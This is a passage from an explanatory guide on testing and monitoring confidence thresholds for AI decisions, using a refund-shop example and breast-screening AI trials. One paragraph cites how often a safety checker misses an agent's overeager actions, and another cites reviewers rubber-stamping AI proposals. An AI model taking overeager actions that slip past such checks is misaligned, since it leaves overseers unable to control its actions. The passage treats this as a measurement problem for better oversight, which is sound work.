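| 1 to 5 | 50% | 2.6% | 6.0 |
| 1 to 9 | About 90% | 1.2% | 5.3 |

Clearing the least suspicious half of the examinations would have missed about 0.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Clearing the next 40% would have missed another 0.7.

One gate can look better than another simply because it accepts fewer cases, so a fair comparison needs equal coverage. The shop's two thresholds, 0.90 for ordinary refunds and 0.9875 for those where an error costs $400, together accept 770 of the 1,000 decisions. A fixed gate can match that coverage by accepting all 500 decisions scored 0.99 and a random 270 of the 300 scored 0.95.

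| Gate | Accepted | Wrong among them | $400 errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.90 | 800 | 20 | 2.0 | $2,700 |
| Fixed, at equal coverage | 770 | 18.5 | 1.85 | $2,723 |
| Two thresholds | 770 | 18.5 | 0.5 | $2,250 |

The two thresholds have a slightly lower selective risk than the fixed threshold of 0.90 (2.4% against 2.5%), but only because they accept fewer decisions. At equal coverage, both approaches make the same number of errors, but fewer of the errors are serious with two thresholds. A test that only counted errors would not show this difference.

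*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for tools that infer voters' race or ethnicity from their names. Language models may decline to label a voter, while many older tools label everyone. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 89.3% of the voters it labelled, and the specialised program pyethnicity was right on 90.0% of the same voters. The researchers also let the other tools skip their least confident cases until they labelled the same share of voters as a language model. They concluded that the language models' high accuracy came largely from abstaining. Haiku still had some real advantage, because it beat every tool based on census data on the shared voters.

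### Checking the direction of the threshold

It is also useful to test a gate with an external threshold by running the same cases at several thresholds, as suggested earlier for thresholds stated in a prompt. The developer should list any case that the gate rejected at one threshold but accepted at a higher one. Comparing total coverage is not enough, because the total stays the same if raising the threshold makes the gate wrongly accept ten cases and rightly reject ten others.

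The list should be empty. A case on it usually means either that the system computed a new, partly random score for each run or that a comparison in the code is reversed.

A dynamic threshold needs the same check for each input that changes it. If the shop raises the cost of an error from $50 to $400 for every test case, no refund should move from review to automatic approval. If it cuts the reviewers' hours, no refund should move from automatic approval to review.

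### How much data rare errors need

Anthropic's estimate that auto mode's checker misses 17% of overeager actions is based on only 52 cases. The table shows how slowly the 95% interval narrows as the sample grows. The intervals are calculated with the Wilson formula used earlier for agents' records.

| Misses | Dangerous actions tested | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
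| 34 | 200 | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| 170 | 1,000 | 17% | 15% to 19% |

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a developer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. After 52 cases with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. It would take 1,000 such cases to lower that limit to about 0.3%.

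For the false acceptance rate, n is the number of dangerous or wrong decisions only. Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions gave a precise false rejection rate but no information about false acceptances. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample has to contain 200,000 actions to include 200 dangerous ones. Developers therefore usually collect or invent dangerous cases, which may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Similar cases also add less information than the same number of varied ones, because 50 versions of one attack may all succeed or all fail.

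Comparing two gates takes even more data. The shop would need about 14,000 accepted decisions from each gate to have an 80% chance of telling a selective risk of 2.5% from one of 2.0%. Reviewing all 28,000 at $5 each would cost $140,000. Running both gates on the same cases is much cheaper, because only the cases where their decisions differ need labels. The gate with two thresholds and the fixed gate with equal coverage differ on about 54 of 1,000 refunds.

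### Accuracy gaps between groups

In the earlier example, 10% of accepted refunds for international orders were wrong, far more than for domestic orders. The gate itself can cause most of a gap like this. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 refunds are for international orders, and before the gate the agent is almost as accurate on these as on domestic ones.

| Orders | Right before the gate | Held back at 0.90 | Right among those accepted |
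|---|---|---|---|
| 880 domestic | 92.7% | 180 | 98.6% |
| 120 international | 90.8% | 20 | 90.0% |
| All | 92.5% | 200 | 97.5% |

Overall accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, while accuracy on international orders falls slightly. The accuracy gap between domestic and international orders grows from about 2 points to almost 9. The shop would not notice the wider gap from the overall figure, because seven in eight accepted refunds are domestic.

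This can happen when the agent relies on a pattern that holds for most cases but not for one group. For example, it may have learned that a parcel with no final delivery scan never arrived. If foreign couriers often skip that scan, the agent will make confident mistakes on international orders. The gate then removes the decisions the agent was unsure about, nearly all of which are correct for this group.

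Jones and colleagues described the mechanism in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) by looking at each group's distribution of margins, which show both how confident a decision is and whether it is right. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the accuracy gap between groups widens when the model has learned misleading patterns, and the model's accuracy before it abstains on anything strongly indicates how wide the gap will get. Jones and colleagues suggest training the model to do about equally well on every group before adding a gate.

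Jones and colleagues left open how to judge differences in coverage. Salem and colleagues, who later set a separate threshold for each group, point out that applying the same error limit to every group gives fewer answers to groups for which the system makes more errors. They recommend monitoring how often the system answers each group as well as how often it is wrong.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports such figures for models that predict how pupils will do on the learning platform Eedi. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the abstention rate was 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The rate varied more by age, rising from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The researchers don't consider this unfair because they attribute it to differences in difficulty. Giving each age group the same abstention rate would require separate thresholds.

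Lower coverage can harm or help a group, depending on the fallback. A customer waits longer when a refund goes to a reviewer, but a woman may get better care if two radiologists read her mammogram. Developers should therefore report coverage, selective risk and the quality of the fallback for each group.

Equal accuracy across groups is hard to test when some groups are small. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing for it to within 5 percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, in each group. If a group makes up a tenth of the women screened, the whole study needs 100,000 to 150,000 examinations. Their own study included almost 116,000 past examinations, yet one ethnic group had only 21 women with cancer. Small numbers are also a problem when results are broken down by stakes. The shop's two thresholds let through one $400 error in every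 2,000 refunds, so a test on 1,000 refunds may well contain none.

### Recording decisions without applying them

In a silent trial, the gate processes live cases and records what it would have done, while reviewers still decide every case. Their decisions also reveal the right answer for cases the gate would have accepted. The reviewers shouldn't see the system's proposals, or they may just agree with them. For the refund shop, a silent trial costs $5,000 per 1,000 decisions.

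Kelly and colleagues tested Google's AI with 9,266 women at 12 screening sites in London. It ranked the images about as well as it had in the test on past cases, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times. But the threshold, set mainly on data from 2016, was far too low. At one of the two screening services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

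After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, aiming for an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. At the first service, the AI's recall rate was then 6.7% and the first reader's was 4.7%, which met the target. At the second, the AI's rate was still 10%, against 4.7% for the first reader. Cancer outcomes were not yet available, so the researchers based the adjustment on recall rates and could not take missed cancers into account.

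Newer X-ray machines were probably one cause. In the earlier data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of women had changed.

Silent trials can also uncover faults outside the model. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran an AI system called Mia alongside normal screening in Aberdeen. A timeout in old software kept the images of 29% of women from reaching Mia, and Mia could not process about 10% of the examinations it did receive. The evaluation covered 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended, or 63%. A developer who measured coverage only on the cases that received a score would overlook the women who were left out.

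The radiologists read every case anyway, so the researchers could compare 17 ways of using the AI on the same women. In their main design, the AI replaces the second reader when it agrees with the first that a woman needs no recall, and it also flags suspicious cases that the readers have cleared. This would have found 10.4% more cancers with 0.8% fewer recalls and up to 31% fewer readings. During the study, the AI actually flagged 1,345 women whom two readers had cleared. Radiologists looked again and recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. The savings in readings were simulated, so the estimate depends on radiologists reading just as carefully if the AI were the only other reader.

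### A randomised trial of AI and radiologists

Only a trial in which the gate affects real decisions can test that assumption. The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination.

The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The readers saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above the system also marked suspicious areas. Examinations that scored above 9.8 carried an extra warning, and the readers were told to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself.

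Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set a safety limit in advance for the trial they report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. At an interim analysis after 80,000 women, they could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual 5. It found 6.1 per 1,000. Throughout the trial, they also watched for a fall in the recall rate, which might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

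The interim analysis shows how well the score divided the women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The second reader therefore concentrated on the 7% of women who had 85% of the cancers found. The manufacturer had set the scale to give about 10% of examinations a score of 10, so even here the threshold selected a smaller share than planned.

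*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one.

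| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work, and the trial ruled out an increase that large. It didn't show a decrease, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026),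 based on a press release from *The Lancet*, presents it as a 12% reduction.

Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. This comparison needs some care because doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group overall, with 76 more found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should show how many were simply found earlier.

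The trial tested the whole system, so it can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the marks on the images. It also didn't compare thresholds. It took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and it recorded no data on ethnicity.

### AI that decides some cases alone

Other studies have given the AI more authority. In a Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers also had every examination read in the standard way, so each of the 31,301 women served as her own comparison. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard reading. However, it recalled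 14.8% more women and did not meet the trial's criterion for recalls.

MASAI and the Spanish trial both used the risk of cancer to decide who reads an image. In a study published in *Radiology* and summarised in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues used a separate measure of confidence. For each examination, the AI gave a probability of cancer and an estimate of how uncertain that probability was. It cleared or recalled the woman itself when it was confident, and left the images to two radiologists when it wasn't.

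The study used 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. The researchers set the thresholds using half of the women and tested the method on the other half. The AI was confident enough to decide 38% of the examinations alone. The method's recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for two radiologists, and its cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations where the AI was confident and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty estimate identified the harder cases.

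The method missed one of the about 166 cancers in the test half that radiologists had found at screening, so the true share of extra misses could be as high as 3%. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, and therefore two human readers. The AI alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman. Verboom suggests that women may find those recalls more acceptable if a radiologist also checks them.

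| Study | What the AI decides | Type of test | Readings | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read | Randomised trial | −44% | +8% | +29% |
| Spanish trial | Clears low-risk women | Both methods on the same women | −64% | +15% | +15% |
| Aberdeen, main design | Replaces the second reader if both see no need for recall, and flags missed cases | Partly live, partly simulated | Up to −31% | −1% | +10% |
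| Utrecht | Clears or recalls when confident | Past cases | −38% | −1% | −1% |

The increase in recalls in MASAI could be due to chance. The studies used different AI systems and different populations, so the table doesn't show which design is best. The Utrecht method has the weakest evidence of safety, because nobody has tried it on current patients and it gives the AI the most freedom.

### Warning signs after release

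A gate that passed every test can still fail after the model is updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on past Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version used in MASAI. A threshold of 10 therefore selects a different group of women after the update. The MASAI researchers plan to store their images so that they can run new versions on cases with known outcomes. The refund shop can also keep a fixed set of old cases and rescore them after every change.

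Audits detect rising error rates slowly. Suppose the error rate among accepted refunds doubles from 2.5% to 5%. The shop needs about 380 random audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it audits one accepted refund in ten, it will have accepted about 3,800 refunds by the time it completes those audits, with about 95 more errors than usual. Changes in rare outcomes take even longer to detect. In the London trial, screening found only 73 cancers in about two months, too few to show much from one week to the next.

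When errors rise, the shop should check the error rate at each score separately. Suppose the accepted refunds shift from 500 scored 0.99 and 300 scored 0.95 to 300 scored 0.99 and 500 scored 0.95. Selective risk rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, but the error rate at each score hasn't changed, so the threshold can stay where it is. If the error rate among refunds scored 0.95 rises from 5% to 18%, as in the earlier example of a changed case mix, the scores need correcting.

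The scores also predict how often reviewers should disagree with the agent. Of the 200 refunds that a threshold of 0.90 sends to review, 55 are wrong, so reviewers who agree with all 200 proposals are probably not checking them. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest risk scores, which suggests that they were using their own judgement. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely more on the AI over time. Fast reviews are weaker evidence of carelessness. In Aberdeen, radiologists spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the cases the AI flagged, and found 3 of the 11 extra cancers in those quick reviews.

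| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rises | The threshold has fallen, an update has raised the scores, or cases have become easier | Read the log of threshold changes, then rescore the fixed set of old cases. If neither has changed, audit accepted cases to see whether errors still match the scores |
| The review queue grows | More cases are arriving, the gate is holding back a larger share, or reviews are taking longer | Compare each of these three figures with a normal week. If the share held back has risen, split it by product, machine or software version |
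| Reviewers always agree with the system | The proposals are right, or reviewers have stopped checking them | Add some cases with known errors, and have a second person decide a sample without seeing the proposals |
| Errors rise among accepted cases | The mix of scores has changed, the scores are no longer calibrated, one group is doing worse, or auditors have become stricter | Compare error rates at each score and in each group, and have the current auditors recheck some old cases |
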